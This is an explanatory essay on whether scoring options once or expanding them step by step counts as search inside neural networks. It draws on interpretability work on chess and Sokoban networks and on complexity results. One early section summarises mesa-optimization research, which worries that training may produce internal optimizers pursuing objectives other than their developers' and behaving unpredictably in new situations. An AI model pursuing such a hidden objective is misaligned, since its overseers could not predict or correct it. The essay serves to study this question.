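# One-Shot Scoring and Iterated Expansion: What Counts as Search Inside a Neural Network

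## What is the difference between scoring options once and expanding them step by step?

In computer science, search means finding, among a set of options, one that meets some condition or does best on some measure. A route planner searches among routes, and a chess engine searches among sequences of moves. Programmers wrote these search procedures by hand, but they don't write one into a neural network. A network is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and training changes them until the outputs suit the task. Some trained networks still choose very well among options, and researchers want to know whether training has built a search procedure inside them.

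The word "search" can cover two quite different ways of choosing. A network might score every option at once and take the highest, or it might score a few options, use those scores to choose which options to build next, and repeat. Researchers disagree over whether the first procedure counts as search. The two procedures also place different demands on a network, which depend on how the network passes information along.

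### Layers, attention and the forward pass

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, transforms it using its weights, and passes the result to the next layer. One run through all the layers, from input to output, is called a forward pass.

The transformer is the type of network behind most current language models. It splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. It keeps a running list for each token position, called the residual stream. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) follows a single token's list through a series of blocks, each with two layers. The first, an attention layer, brings in information from earlier positions. For example, "bank" alone might mean a financial institution, but if "water", "mud" and "fish" appear nearby,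 attention can bring in the context needed to read it as a riverbank. The second, a multilayer perceptron, works on each position separately, combining what attention has gathered and adding associated facts. After the last block, the network converts the list into a score for every possible next token, and the scores into probabilities.

In a standard transformer, attention is the only operation that moves information from one token position to another. *Sightline* (2026), a paper about tracing data through language-model applications, builds its theory on this fact. The attention heads in a layer run in parallel, so none can use what another head in that layer has computed. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats the residual stream as a communication channel. Each layer reads from it and adds its own result, and later layers read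 the sum. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has 96 layers.

Within one pass, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones. Layer 20 can use what layer 5 computed, but not the reverse, because layer 5 has already run. Beckmann and Queloz point out that an attention head at layer 3 can therefore draw on earlier tokens only as they are represented at layer 3. Even if higher layers have computed something useful about those tokens, the head may have to compute it again.

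*Searching for Search* (NicholasKees and janus, 2022), an essay on how one might find search inside a transformer, contrasts transformers with older recurrent networks. In a recurrent network, a block passes information to a copy of itself at the next token. A transformer layer cannot pass anything to itself, and different layers do not share weights. If a procedure has to run three times in a row during one pass, training has to build it in three separate places.

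A language model produces one token per forward pass, and that token joins the input to the next pass, where the lowest layers can use it. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) observe in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* that writing out its reasoning this way, as a chain of thought, is a transformer's only way to pass information from later layers to earlier ones. A model can therefore carry out a long search in text that anyone can read. It is much harder to establish what a network can do before it writes the next token.

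Chess offers a cleaner case, because a chess network can play without writing anything down. A policy network takes in a situation and outputs a probability for each available action. For the policy network in Leela Chess Zero (Leela), a strong chess engine, the situation is a board and the actions are the legal moves. This network is also a transformer, and it treats each of the 64 squares as a position, much as a language model treats a token. The version in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) has 15 layers and about 109 million parameters.

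In normal play, Leela combines that network with Monte Carlo tree search, a hand-written program that explores future positions and calls the network as it goes. According to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), the policy output guides which moves to explore, and a second output, the value, predicts the result of the game from each position the program reaches. This search happens outside the network. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) leaves out the external program and studies the policy network by itself to see which algorithms formed within it. In this setting, the network takes one board and produces one set of move probabilities in a single forward pass.

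### The 2019 definition

Much of the argument about learned search goes back to *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). They worried that training might produce a model that is itself an optimizer, which they called a mesa-optimizer, and that its objective might differ from the one its developers trained it on. They defined an optimizer as a system that is "internally searching through a search space" of possible outputs, policies, plans or strategies for elements that score high on an objective function the system explicitly represents.

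The definition depends on what happens inside a system, not on how it behaves. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, a bottle cap keeps water in the bottle very well but runs no optimization; the optimizer was the person who searched through possible designs and chose it. Similarly, training optimizes an image classifier, but the classifier generally does not optimize anything itself. A planning algorithm does meet the definition, because it searches through possible plans and picks those that do well. The neural network TreeQN, another of their examples, also meets it. TreeQN is a game-playing agent that values its actions by running a tree search over its internal representation of future states. Its designers built in the tree, but Hubinger and colleagues thought that a sufficiently flexible network might learn something similar without having it built in.

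Hubinger later explained, in a 2021 interview on the AI risk podcast AXRP, why the term was defined by mechanism. Two models can behave identically throughout training even if one pursues an internal objective and the other follows a collection of rules of thumb. They may then behave very differently in a new situation, which can't be predicted from their behaviour in training.

The 2019 definition by Hubinger and colleagues does not require search to proceed in steps. TreeQN and most planning algorithms do work in steps, but the definition also covers a system that scores fifty possible outputs side by side and picks the best, provided the system internally represents the objective behind the scores. Hubinger and colleagues noted that no general and precise definition of "optimizer" existed. NicholasKees and janus quote their definition approvingly but find the word "search" no clearer.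 The examples of search that almost everyone accepts, such as Monte Carlo tree search, repeatedly generate candidates, evaluate them, and use the evaluations to refine the set, but the 2019 definition does not mention this repetition.

### Three procedures

Let C be a set of candidates, meaning options that the network represents and could choose: moves, plans, paths or words. Let s(c) be the score of candidate c, a quantity that the network computes for c and that affects whether it chooses c. One-shot scoring is then

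choice = argmax of s(c) over all c in C,

where "argmax" means the candidate with the largest score. The set C has to be complete before any scoring starts, and the network scores each member once.

The alternative is to build candidates in successive steps. Write C(t) for the set at step t. In unguided expansion,

C(t+1) = expand(C(t)),

where "expand" is any rule that makes new candidates out of old ones, such as adding every legal next move to each sequence of moves. Scores play no part in the rule. Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Not All Thinking is Created Equal*, use a rule of this kind to analyse small transformers. Their networks receive a list of statements of the form "A is B" and have to work out which of two names follows from a given starting name. The first set contains only the starting name, and each later set contains everything that one statement connects to a member of the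 set before. Cheng and Zhang compared the networks' internal states with this sequence of sets. The answer comes from seeing which of the two names turns up, and no name along the way is better or worse than another.

Score-guided expansion adds one ingredient:

C(t+1) = expand(C(t), s(t)),

where s(t) stands for the scores of the candidates in C(t). A simple version expands only the highest-scoring candidate and drops the rest. "Iterated expansion" is a convenient common name for the unguided and score-guided forms.

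Textbook search algorithms can be unguided or guided by scores. *A Generic Searching Algorithm*, a section of an artificial intelligence textbook, describes a program that keeps a "frontier" of paths from a starting point and extends them step by step. If the program always extends the oldest path, it runs breadth-first search, which is unguided. If it extends the path that looks most promising, it runs best-first search, which is guided by scores.

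In one-shot scoring, no score depends on any other. A single processor may score fifty candidates one after another, but the procedure is still one-shot because changing the order would not change the scores. In score-guided expansion, the second batch of candidates depends on the scores of the first, so even a thousand processors could not start on the second batch until the first had been scored.

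Optimization theory measures this difference as adaptivity. *Parallelization does not Accelerate Convex Optimization* (2018) defines an algorithm as r-adaptive if it makes its queries in r rounds, where each query returns the value of one point and can depend on answers from earlier rounds but not from its own. *A polynomial lower bound on adaptive complexity of submodular maximization* (2020) uses the same idea to measure an algorithm's "sequentiality". One-shot scoring takes one round. So does unguided expansion that leaves all the scoring to the end, even if building the candidates took twenty steps, because none of those steps depended on a score. Adaptivity therefore differs from serial depth, the length of the longest chain of operations in which each needs the result of the one before. The twenty building steps add a good deal to the serial depth but nothing to the adaptivity. The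 number of layers in a network limits its serial depth.

### A puzzle with 27 lines

Suppose a puzzle offers three first moves, A, B and C, and three options at each of the next two moves, so there are 27 complete lines. The solver scores the first moves 7 for A, 5 for B and 2 for C. The best complete line scores 10 and starts with C. Like a chess sacrifice, C looks bad at first because it gives something up, but the line wins more back on the third move.

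The cheapest procedure scores the three first moves and stops. It needs three evaluations in one round, and it picks A.

Scoring every complete line takes 27 evaluations, again in one round, and finds the line worth 10. However, the solver needs all 27 lines before scoring starts. Training could in principle have stored them in the weights if the puzzle never changes, but for a new puzzle the solver has to build them from the rules by unguided expansion, going from 3 partial lines to 9 and then to 27.

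The solver can instead expand only the best option at each level. It scores A, B and C and keeps A. It then scores A's three continuations, say at 6, 8 and 4, and keeps the second. Finally, it scores the three moves that can follow, at 5, 8 and 7, and settles on a line worth 8. This takes nine evaluations in three rounds, a third as many as scoring every line, but it misses the best line. The solver lost that line in the first round, when it discarded all 18 lines that begin with B or C after a single comparison. C's score of 2 was a wrong estimate of lines that the solver had not yet built.

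| Procedure | Evaluations | Rounds of scoring | Value of the line or move found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score the first moves only | 3 | 1 | Move A; no line examined |
| Score all complete lines | 27 | 1 | 10 |
| Expand the best option at each level | 9 | 3 | 8 |

A solver can compromise by keeping a few options at each level. Keeping the best two takes 3 + 6 + 6 = 15 evaluations and still loses C, which ranks third. Keeping the best three takes 3 + 9 + 9 = 21. C then survives the first cut, but the solver finds the best line only if that line's first two moves rank among the top three of nine in the second round. If the scoring of first moves were better and gave C a high score from the start, nine evaluations could have been enough.

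In a transformer, scoring 27 lines in one round requires width, the amount of computation the network can do in parallel at one step. Scoring nine lines in three rounds requires less width but more layers, because the scores for A, B and C must be ready in some layer before a higher layer can build the continuations of A. The network also needs the scoring machinery at three different depths.

We could not tell from a policy network's output which of these it had done, because in every case the output is a probability for each of A, B and C. A network that gives C the highest probability may have scored all 27 lines or expanded a few of them, or it may have learned from similar puzzles that moves like C tend to work, without representing any continuations.

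## Does scoring every option once count as search?

Suppose researchers looked inside a network and established that it had scored all 27 lines of the puzzle side by side and picked the best. They would still disagree about whether it had searched. On an inclusive view, it had, because it represented a set of options, computed how good each one was, and chose accordingly. On a strict view, it had only made a selection, because search requires the result of examining some options to affect which options come next.

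### The inclusive view

The 2019 definition of an optimizer fits the inclusive view because it includes a space of options and an objective but no steps. Hubinger and colleagues explain in a footnote that they care about search because they worry about optimization towards a coherent but unsafe objective, and they assume that a system that searches has enough structure for us to expect a coherent objective in it. They don't know whether search is necessary or sufficient for this. An objective inside a network can determine a one-shot choice as well as guide a long search, so their concern gave them no reason to require steps.

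Several technical fields also use the word this way. In exhaustive search, a program checks every option, such as all 1,000 settings of a three-digit lock, and the result for one setting doesn't change what the others are. In random search, a program draws options at random, tests each one and keeps the best. Content-addressable memory, a type of computer hardware, compares a query with every stored entry simultaneously, and engineers call this searching the memory. Psychologists call it parallel visual search when people spot a red letter among green ones about equally fast no matter how many green ones there are.

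Economists have worked the idea out in detail for shoppers. *Empirical Search and Consideration Sets* (Honka, Hortaçsu and Wildenbeest, 2019) traces the subject to George Stigler, who in 1961 gave the name "search" to canvassing several sellers for the best price. In Stigler's model, the shopper decides beforehand how many sellers to visit, visits them all, and buys from the cheapest. Honka and colleagues call this simultaneous or parallel search because the shopper commits to a set of sellers before the first visit, even if the visits happen one after another.

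For example, suppose that prices are equally likely to fall anywhere between £10 and £20, that the first visit is free, and that each further visit costs £1 in time and trouble. The lowest of k prices then averages 10 + 10/(k + 1) pounds, and the visits cost k − 1 pounds. The average total is £15 for one seller, £14.33 for two, £14.50 for three and £15 for four, so the shopper should plan on two visits. Under this plan, the shopper makes the second visit even if the first seller asks £10, the lowest possible price. Partly to remove this oddity, economists developed models of sequential search, in which the shopper decides after each price whether to go on. They use the word "search" for both the fixed plan and the sequential one.

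A defender of the strict view can answer that usage proves little, but the argument for this would also exclude chess programs, and hardly anyone doubts that they search. The argument is that economists may use "search" to mean learning something new about the world, as a shopper does by visiting a seller, whereas a network that scores its options only works out the consequences of information it already has. A chess program does the same, since it has the board and the rules from the start.

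Another argument for the inclusive view starts from an ordinary program loop that scores the 27 lines in turn and remembers the best so far. Most people would call this a search, yet it is still one-shot scoring, and 27 processors could do the same work at once. If search depends on which algorithm a system runs, either both versions are search or neither is. The strict side's best reply is that neither is, because the loop repeats an operation without using one line's score to decide what to examine next. That reply is consistent, but it implies that an exhaustive search is not search, even if it runs for a year.

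A third argument, based on how the system works, is that one-shot scoring can be retargetable, as NicholasKees and janus expect a general search procedure to be. A procedure is retargetable if the thing it looks for is an input and not a fixed part of the procedure. In Monte Carlo tree search, the target is an evaluation function. In A*, a route-finding algorithm, it is a destination, which the algorithm uses to estimate the remaining distance. In one-shot scoring, if someone replaces the rule that scores the 27 lines, the solver picks whichever line does best under the new rule, with no other change. A set of rules of thumb, such as "moves like C tend to work", has no separate target to replace.

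This argument has limits. A new scoring rule can only redirect a one-shot solver to a line already in its set, whereas it would make a score-guided solver start building different lines. Training also may not keep the scoring rule in one place where it can be replaced. Finally, NicholasKees and janus connect retargetability with generality and modular design, not with iteration, so a network could iterate without being retargetable.

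### The strict view

The strict view draws on the standard examples of search, which NicholasKees and janus describe as cases where evaluations of some candidates guide the refinement of the rest. Early artificial intelligence research described problem-solving as a similar process, in which a program generates a possible solution and keeps modifying it until it passes a test. Programs work this way because they can't examine every option. A chess program, for example, has to choose which line to examine next, and its strength depends on choosing well. A system that could examine every option at once would not have to make that choice.

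*Searching for Fundamentals and Commonalities of Search* (Hutchinson, Stephens and colleagues, 2012) reports a similar view from a discussion among mostly behavioural biologists. The group listed four components of search: a goal, uncertainty about where the goal is, changes of position suited to finding it, and often a rule for stopping. "Position" can mean a place, a time of day or a focus of attention. The group described most search as sequential and held that "a single-step process of selection between options is not search". In their view, the options should change from step to step, and earlier information should inform later choices.

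In some of the group's examples, whether something counts as search depends more on uncertainty than on steps. Leafing through a book for a passage is search, but using the index is not, because the index already gives the location. A network that has memorised the best move for a position is like the index. A network that computes 27 scores is harder to classify, because it has no answer until it has computed them but doesn't go through a sequence of changing options.

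Hutchinson and colleagues tried and failed to agree on a one-sentence definition. Their subject favours a sequential view of search because an animal can be in only one place at a time. They accept several agents searching in parallel, provided that each agent works sequentially, but a network layer that evaluates many options at once contains no such agents. Their definition is good evidence of how biologists use the word "search", but weaker evidence of how to apply it to networks.

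Researchers who study the insides of networks sometimes set a strict standard too. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. They list four things that a search algorithm needs:

- a representation of states;
- a transition model, which gives the states that each action leads to;
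- a heuristic that determines which states to expand;
- a value function that determines which plan to choose at the end.

One-shot scoring needs a value function and some representation of the options. It doesn't need a heuristic for choosing what to expand, because it doesn't expand anything.

NicholasKees and janus, whose essay gives the strict picture of search, also describe search more loosely, as narrowing a large space of candidates to one solution. Finding one solution among 2^N candidates then amounts to N bits of optimization. By this measure, picking one of 27 lines gives about 4.8 bits, whether the solver scores them all at once or works through them in stages.

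### What each view has to give up

Requiring iteration would exclude exhaustive search from the definition of search, while dropping the requirement would include picking the best of three options in one step. The second consequence is fairly easy to accept, because most definitions admit trivial cases. Putting three names in order, for example, is still sorting. But under the broader definition, we learn little about how a network handles a hard problem from being told that it searches.

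A planner in *Second Thoughts* (2026) shows how close the two cases can be. In each of four rounds, it draws 256 sequences of eight actions and estimates the value of each from four simulated runs. It then centres the next round's draws on a weighted average of the 32 best sequences, giving higher-scoring ones more weight. Each round on its own is one-shot scoring, because the planner draws all 256 sequences before it scores any of them, but the scores from one round affect which sequences it draws in the next. On the strict view, the same code set to run one round instead of four would no longer count as search. A defender of that view could reasonably reply that with only one round, the scores never affect later draws.

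The inclusive view may also count every classifier as searching, since an image classifier computes a score for each of its labels and outputs the highest. Hubinger and colleagues exclude image classifiers in general, and an inclusive definition can do the same by requiring an objective that the network represents. A high score for "cat" indicates that the picture probably shows a cat, and the network can compute it without representing a standard for what makes an answer good. But the last layer of a policy network has much the same form as a classifier's, so researchers would have to look in earlier layers for options and a measure of their worth.

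### Earlier options and earlier scores

"Iteration" can mean that later options depend on earlier options, or that they depend on earlier scores. Breadth-first search is unguided, so it is iterative only in the first sense.

| Procedure | Do later options depend on earlier options? | Do later options depend on earlier scores? |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search of a fixed list | No | No |
| Random search | No | No |
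| Breadth-first search | Yes | No |
| Best-first search | Yes | Yes |
| The planner in *Second Thoughts* | Yes | Yes |

Researchers often use "search" without saying which kind of dependence they mean. Cheng and Zhang describe a "recurrent search algorithm" in their paper's subtitle, but their expansion rule uses no scores. They also compared the networks with a backward version, which starts from both possible answers and follows the connections in reverse, also without scores.

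Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, use the word "search" for a Sokoban agent that extends its plans step by step from the boxes towards the targets. An agent could do this whether or not scores guide the expansion. The paper also describes the agent as evaluating plans while it constructs them, which suggests score-guided expansion if the evaluations affect what the agent builds next.

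If the strict view requires only dependence on earlier options, breadth-first search qualifies, but so do many other programs, such as one that counts from 1 to 27 by making each number from the one before. The argument from scarcity also doesn't support this version, because breadth-first search doesn't decide which options deserve more effort. If the strict view also requires dependence on earlier scores, it fits the argument from scarcity but excludes breadth-first search, which textbooks present as a standard search algorithm.

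In the secretary problem, an employer interviews candidates in random order and decides after each one whether to hire that person or see the next. Hutchinson and colleagues call this the archetypal case of sequential search, even though the quality of early candidates affects only whether the employer sees anyone else, not who comes next. Their version of the strict view is therefore weaker than one that requires scores to guide expansion, since it requires only that earlier scores affect when the process stops.

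### Positions in between

Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* divides optimization into two clusters. A selection process can construct any option, gets feedback on its quality, and is judged only on its final output. A control process, such as the guidance system of a heat-seeking missile, takes a single path through the world, and every decision along the way counts. The simplest selection process is a filter that accepts some things and rejects others. Demski considers a filter limited in power because it allows only one iteration, but he still classes it as selection.

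The effort needed to evaluate an option connects the two clusters, selection and control. When evaluation takes very little effort, a system can check every option and output the best. When evaluation is infeasible, the system has to commit to an option without testing any, which is pure control. Between these extremes, an algorithm has to choose what to evaluate next. Demski sees this choice as a small control problem inside the selection process, since the algorithm can't recover the effort it spends on each evaluation. One-shot scoring and score-guided search then differ in how much control the selection involves. Demski calls the clusters informal and admits to still being somewhat confused about the boundary.

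Economists describe this continuum with two numbers. *Testing Models of Consumer Search* (De los Santos, Hortaçsu and Wildenbeest, 2009) describes a model by Morgan and Manning in which a shopper chooses how many sellers to sample at a time and how many times to sample. A single large sample gives Stigler's fixed set, and repeated samples of one give sequential search. In laboratory experiments by Harrison and Morgan, people used the more flexible strategy when the rules allowed it. A researcher could likewise describe a network by how many options it scores per round and how many rounds it runs, without first deciding whether one round counts as search.

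Researchers might also avoid the dispute by looking separately for the parts of search, which are generating, evaluating, comparing, modifying and discarding options. Each is easier to define than search itself. But these parts can be connected in different ways. A network might generate and evaluate options without the evaluations ever affecting what it generates next, and the strict and inclusive views differ on whether search requires that effect.

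Some chess research draws the line at comparison. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* reports look-ahead along a single line of play and leaves open whether the network compares several lines, which its authors say one might call search. The later study *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* reports evidence that the network does consider several. On this view a network that scores 27 lines at once is searching, and one that follows a single line for seven moves is only looking ahead. (Descriptions of chess networks as playing "without search" usually mean something else, that no external program explores positions.)

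Requiring comparison may be too strict, however. johnswentworth (2022), in *What's General-Purpose Search*, reports that people in a discussion of AI safety had radically different pictures of search. The post defines general-purpose search by its input and output, as a process that takes a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves it or scores well. Oliver Sourbut objects in a comment that this definition would include solving a least-squares problem, such as fitting a line to data, by inverting a matrix. Sourbut thinks search requires weighing proposals, and this calculation produces the answer without weighing any.

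Sourbut adds that search can involve only one proposal. A practised problem-solver may think of a method, judge that it will work and apply it without iterating. This still counts as search because a different judgement would have led to a different proposal. On this account, whether a system searches depends partly on what it would have done if an evaluation had come out differently, which researchers can test by changing the evaluation.

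### Changing a score to see what follows

In the puzzle, the solver first scores A at 7, B at 5 and C at 2. Suppose a researcher raises C's score to 9 and changes nothing else. A solver that scores only the first moves now picks C and builds nothing further. A solver that always builds all 27 lines still makes the same choice, because it chooses by the scores of complete lines. A solver that expands the best option at each level now builds C's three continuations instead of A's, so it is the only one of the three in which the changed score affects which options are built later.

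The researcher has to look at those later options as well as the final choice, because the solver that scores first moves and the solver that expands the best option both switch to C. To test whether later options depend on earlier ones, the researcher would delete C instead of changing its score. If the solver builds its lines step by step, the nine lines that begin with C should also disappear. The inclusive view needs a simpler test, in which changing the scores of complete options, or the rule that produces them, should redirect the choice.

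Economists have tried to distinguish such procedures using behaviour alone. In the basic sequential model, a shopper who knows the range of prices buys as soon as one falls below a fixed threshold, and so never returns to an earlier shop unless there are no others left to try. De los Santos and colleagues found that many shoppers did return in browsing records for online book purchases. They also tested a model in which shoppers learn about prices as they go, and concluded that a model with a fixed set of shops described the behaviour better. But shoppers visited only about 1.3 shops per purchase on average, so at least seven purchases in ten involved a single shop. The records therefore contain limited evidence about sequence, and a network's output contains even less.

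Researchers therefore intervene on the network's internal state. In activation patching, they replace part of that state with the corresponding part from a run on a different input and measure what changes. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* uses this method to measure effects on the probability of the best move. If that probability changes, the replaced information matters to the choice. To show that scores guide expansion, researchers would also have to change a score without changing the option it belongs to, and then check which options appear in later layers.

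Finding the options may be the hardest part of search. In an example from johnswentworth, a person planning a trip to the grocery store notices that free time is scarce and shops are plentiful, so they first find a gap in the calendar and then pick a shop nearby, rather than generating complete plans and comparing them. NicholasKees and janus make a similar point about chess, where a player might search among threats that any good plan has to deal with. If a network works like this, an experiment that tests only for complete lines of play could miss the search.

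Taufeeque and colleagues ran an experiment close to the one described here. Their Sokoban network builds a route for a box both forwards from the box and backwards from the target. In one level, the backward route reaches a junction and takes the branch with the stronger internal signal, which leads to a dead end. The wall there produces a negative signal, which spreads back along the route and weakens the branch. The network then builds the other branch and finds the solution. When Taufeeque and colleagues forced the signal at the wall to be positive, the network did not backtrack and tried to run the route through the wall.

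Changing an early evaluation changed which route the network went on to build, as score-guided expansion predicts. But the experiment does not completely separate scores from options, because this network uses the same signals for both. A positive signal on a square marks it as part of the route and also strengthens that route against competing routes. Forcing the signal to be positive may therefore have marked the wall as passable as well as marking the route as good.

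## What does it add to let earlier scores guide later options?

The Sokoban network of Taufeeque and colleagues built a second branch only after the first returned a bad signal. Waiting for scores takes extra rounds, but the solver may never have to build or score most of the options. Computer scientists have measured this tradeoff for several problems, with one-shot scoring as the extreme case that uses a single round.

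### A sorted list

Suppose a solver has to find where a new name belongs in an alphabetical list of 999,999 names. There are a million possible places, including the two ends. Each comparison with a name on the list shows only whether the new name comes before or after it. A solver that makes one comparison per round should start with the middle name, discard the half that cannot contain the new name, and repeat with the other half. This method, called binary search, takes at most 20 rounds, because 2^20 is the first power of two above a million.

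Snir (1985), in *On Parallel Searching*, analysed a solver that makes p comparisons at the same time. It picks p names that divide the remaining stretch of the list into p + 1 roughly equal parts, and the answers show which part to keep. For a list of n names, the number of rounds is the smallest r for which

(p + 1)^r ≥ n + 1.

Snir also proved that no method does better in the worst case. Because the list is sorted, p comparisons can only place the new name in one of p + 1 parts, so the answers from r rounds can distinguish at most (p + 1)^r places. For 999,999 names, the formula gives these numbers:

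| Comparisons per round | Rounds | Most comparisons in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 9 | 6 | 54 |
| 99 | 3 | 297 |
| 999 | 2 | 1,998 |
| 999,999 | 1 | 999,999 |

With only one round, the solver must compare the new name with every name on the list. A second round cuts the total to 1,998 comparisons, because the first 999 leave only 1,000 places where the new name could go. Eighteen more rounds together save fewer than 2,000 comparisons. *Searching, Sorting, and Cake Cutting in Rounds* (Brânzei, Paparas and Recker, 2020) proves that, for a list of n names, the minimum number of comparisons over k rounds grows in proportion to k × n^(1/k), even for methods that choose their comparisons at random.

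In this problem, making more comparisons per round is a poor substitute for running more rounds. A solver that makes 999 comparisons at a time finishes only ten times sooner than one that makes them one at a time. Parallel comparisons help far more in other tasks. According to *Searching, merging, and sorting in parallel computation*, n processors can merge two sorted lists of n items each in 1.893 log₂ log₂ n + 4 comparison steps. For a million items that is about 12 steps, while a single processor might need almost two million.

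Snir's formula also assumes that every processor receives the result of each round immediately. If only one processor at a time can read a given memory location, passing on the results takes about as much time as the extra comparisons save. Scores can guide later options only if they reach the part of the system that builds those options.

### An unsorted list

Now shuffle the list and ask the solver to find one particular name on it. Checking an entry shows whether it is the right one but gives no hint about where to look next. A solver with one round has to check all n entries. With two rounds, it can check a random half first. Half the time it finds the name there and stops, so on average it makes n/2 + ½ × n/2 = 3n/4 checks. With k equal batches the average is

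n(k + 1)/(2k),

and Brânzei and colleagues proved that no method can beat this by more than one check. For 1,000 entries, this comes to 1,000 checks in one round, 750 in two, 550 in ten, and about 500 if the solver checks one entry at a time.

Feedback can therefore at most halve the work here, and only on average, since the right name may be the last one the solver checks. The whole saving comes from stopping early. This still counts as search on the weaker version of the strict view, which only requires earlier results to affect when the process stops. A standard network would not save even this computation, because a forward pass runs every layer regardless of what the early layers compute.

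To find an entry in a shuffled list of a million, a solver that checks one entry at a time needs about 500,000 checks on average. If the list is sorted, it needs at most 20 comparisons. The solver is equally free to iterate in both cases, but in a sorted list each comparison also rules out many entries it has never looked at.

### A game tree

An average chess position has about 35 legal moves. A ply is one move by one side, so looking four plies ahead gives about 35^4, or 1.5 million, lines. A program using minimax could build all these lines by unguided expansion, score the final positions, and work backwards, assuming that each side picks its best move. The Wikipedia article *Alpha–beta pruning* describes a method that chooses the same move as minimax but skips lines that cannot affect the decision.

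*Best-Case Analysis of Alpha-Beta Pruning*, a short teaching note, illustrates this with a game that has three options at each of three plies, which gives 27 lines of play. The program makes the first and third moves, and its opponent makes the second.

The program starts with its first possible move and the opponent's first reply. Its three continuations score 4, 1 and −2, so it would take the 4. It then looks at the opponent's second reply, where the first continuation scores 6. The opponent can limit the program to 4 by choosing the first reply, so it would never choose the second, and the program can skip the other two continuations. The third reply's first continuation scores 7, so the program drops that reply for the same reason. The first move is therefore worth 4.

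After the program's second possible move, the opponent's first reply leaves continuations worth 1, −1 and −4. The second move is therefore worth at most 1, which is worse than the 4 that the program already has, so the program skips the other six lines that start with it. The opponent's first reply to the third move limits that move to 3, so the program skips the rest of its lines too. The program has scored 11 of the 27 lines, and the other 16 could not have changed its choice.

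Knuth and Moore analysed the method in 1975. With b moves per position and d plies, the smallest number of lines it can examine is

b^⌈d/2⌉ + b^⌊d/2⌋ − 1,

where the brackets round d/2 up and down. This gives 9 + 3 − 1 = 11 for the small game and 1,225 + 1,225 − 1 = 2,449 for four plies of chess, or about one line in 613.

The two large terms come from the two things the program has to show. To show that it can get at least a certain value, it needs only one good move at each of its own turns but must consider all 35 replies at each of the opponent's turns, which makes 35² lines. To show that it cannot get more, it must consider all 35 of its own moves at each turn but only one good reply to each, which makes another 35² lines. One line belongs to both groups.

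A program with enough width could score those 2,449 lines in a single round if they were identified in advance, but which lines they are depends on the scores. If alpha-beta tries moves in the worst order, it examines all 1,500,625 lines. The teaching note recommends scoring the positions quickly, then trying the promising moves first. Researchers have reported programs whose search trees are at most 50% larger than the smallest possible tree.

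Alpha-beta uses earlier scores to decide what to try first and what to skip. Trying lines in a poor order slows the search but doesn't change the move that the program picks. It skips a line only when the scores it already has prove that the line can't affect that choice. In the 27-line puzzle, by contrast, discarding move C on a wrong estimate lost the best line.

### How many rounds a problem requires

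The formula for the sorted list gives the exact number of rounds because each answer has a simple meaning. For harder problems, computer scientists study how the number of rounds required, called the problem's adaptive complexity, grows with the size of the problem.

Consider a city that has n possible sites for air-quality sensors and enough money for k of them. The value f(S) of a set of sites S is the area that its sensors cover. A new sensor adds less when others already cover part of its area, so whenever the set S is contained in a larger set T and site a is in neither,

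f(S with a) − f(S) ≥ f(T with a) − f(T).

A function with this property is called submodular. If adding a site never lowers the value, the function is also monotone.

There are about 17 trillion ways to place ten sensors among 100 sites, far too many to list. The standard greedy algorithm places one sensor at a time, at the site that adds the most value. This takes ten rounds and at most 955 evaluations, and it guarantees at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value. But placing k sensors among n sites takes k rounds, and k can be nearly as large as n.

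Balkanski and Singer (2018), in *The Adaptive Complexity of Maximizing a Submodular Function*, asked how few rounds would be enough if a solver could make polynomially many evaluations in each, meaning no more than some fixed power of n, such as n³. They found an algorithm that gets arbitrarily close to a third of the best value in a number of rounds proportional to log n. They also proved that no algorithm can reliably get even 1/log n of the best value in log n/(12 log log n) rounds. More generally, for any r up to log n, r rounds cannot guarantee a fraction of the best value larger than

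(r + 3) log² n / n^(1/(2r + 2)).

For one round this is 4 log² n / n^(1/4), which shrinks towards zero as n grows. A solver limited to one round and a number of evaluations polynomial in n therefore cannot guarantee any fixed fraction of the best value.

These results are asymptotic and rule nothing out at moderate sizes. For a million elements, log n/(12 log log n) is less than one round, and the one-round formula gives a fraction above 1.

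To prove the lower bound, Balkanski and Singer secretly divide the elements into layers around a small central set, which is the best choice. Each layer is much smaller than the one outside it. They then define a function in which elements of the central set always add their full value. Elements of any other layer add their full value only until the chosen set contains log² n elements from that layer, and further ones add very little.

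A solver can recognise a layer only by evaluating a set that exceeds that layer's limit. Very large sets exceed many limits at once, but the function gives all such sets the same value. Smaller sets consist mainly of elements from the outermost unidentified layer. They almost certainly contain too few elements from the inner layers to reach those layers' limits, and below its limit an inner layer looks exactly like the central set. The solver can therefore identify only one layer per round, and must remove that layer before it can detect the next. Extra evaluations in the same round don't help, because the chance that any one of them exposes an inner layer is smaller than one over any fixed power of n.

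Balkanski and Singer complete the proof by removing rounds one at a time. The answers in the first round are almost certainly the same however the inner layers are arranged. A solver that succeeds in r rounds could therefore skip the first and succeed in r − 1 rounds on the rest of the onion. Repeating this step leads to a solver that has to find the central set without evaluating anything, which it can do only by luck.

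Their algorithm for the positive result estimates how much each element adds, on average, to a random set. If random sets are already good, it keeps the best one it has sampled. Otherwise it discards every element that adds little. This removes a fixed share of the elements each round, so the number of rounds grows only with log n. The algorithm thus uses the scores of a few sampled sets to rule out an enormous number of sets it never evaluates.

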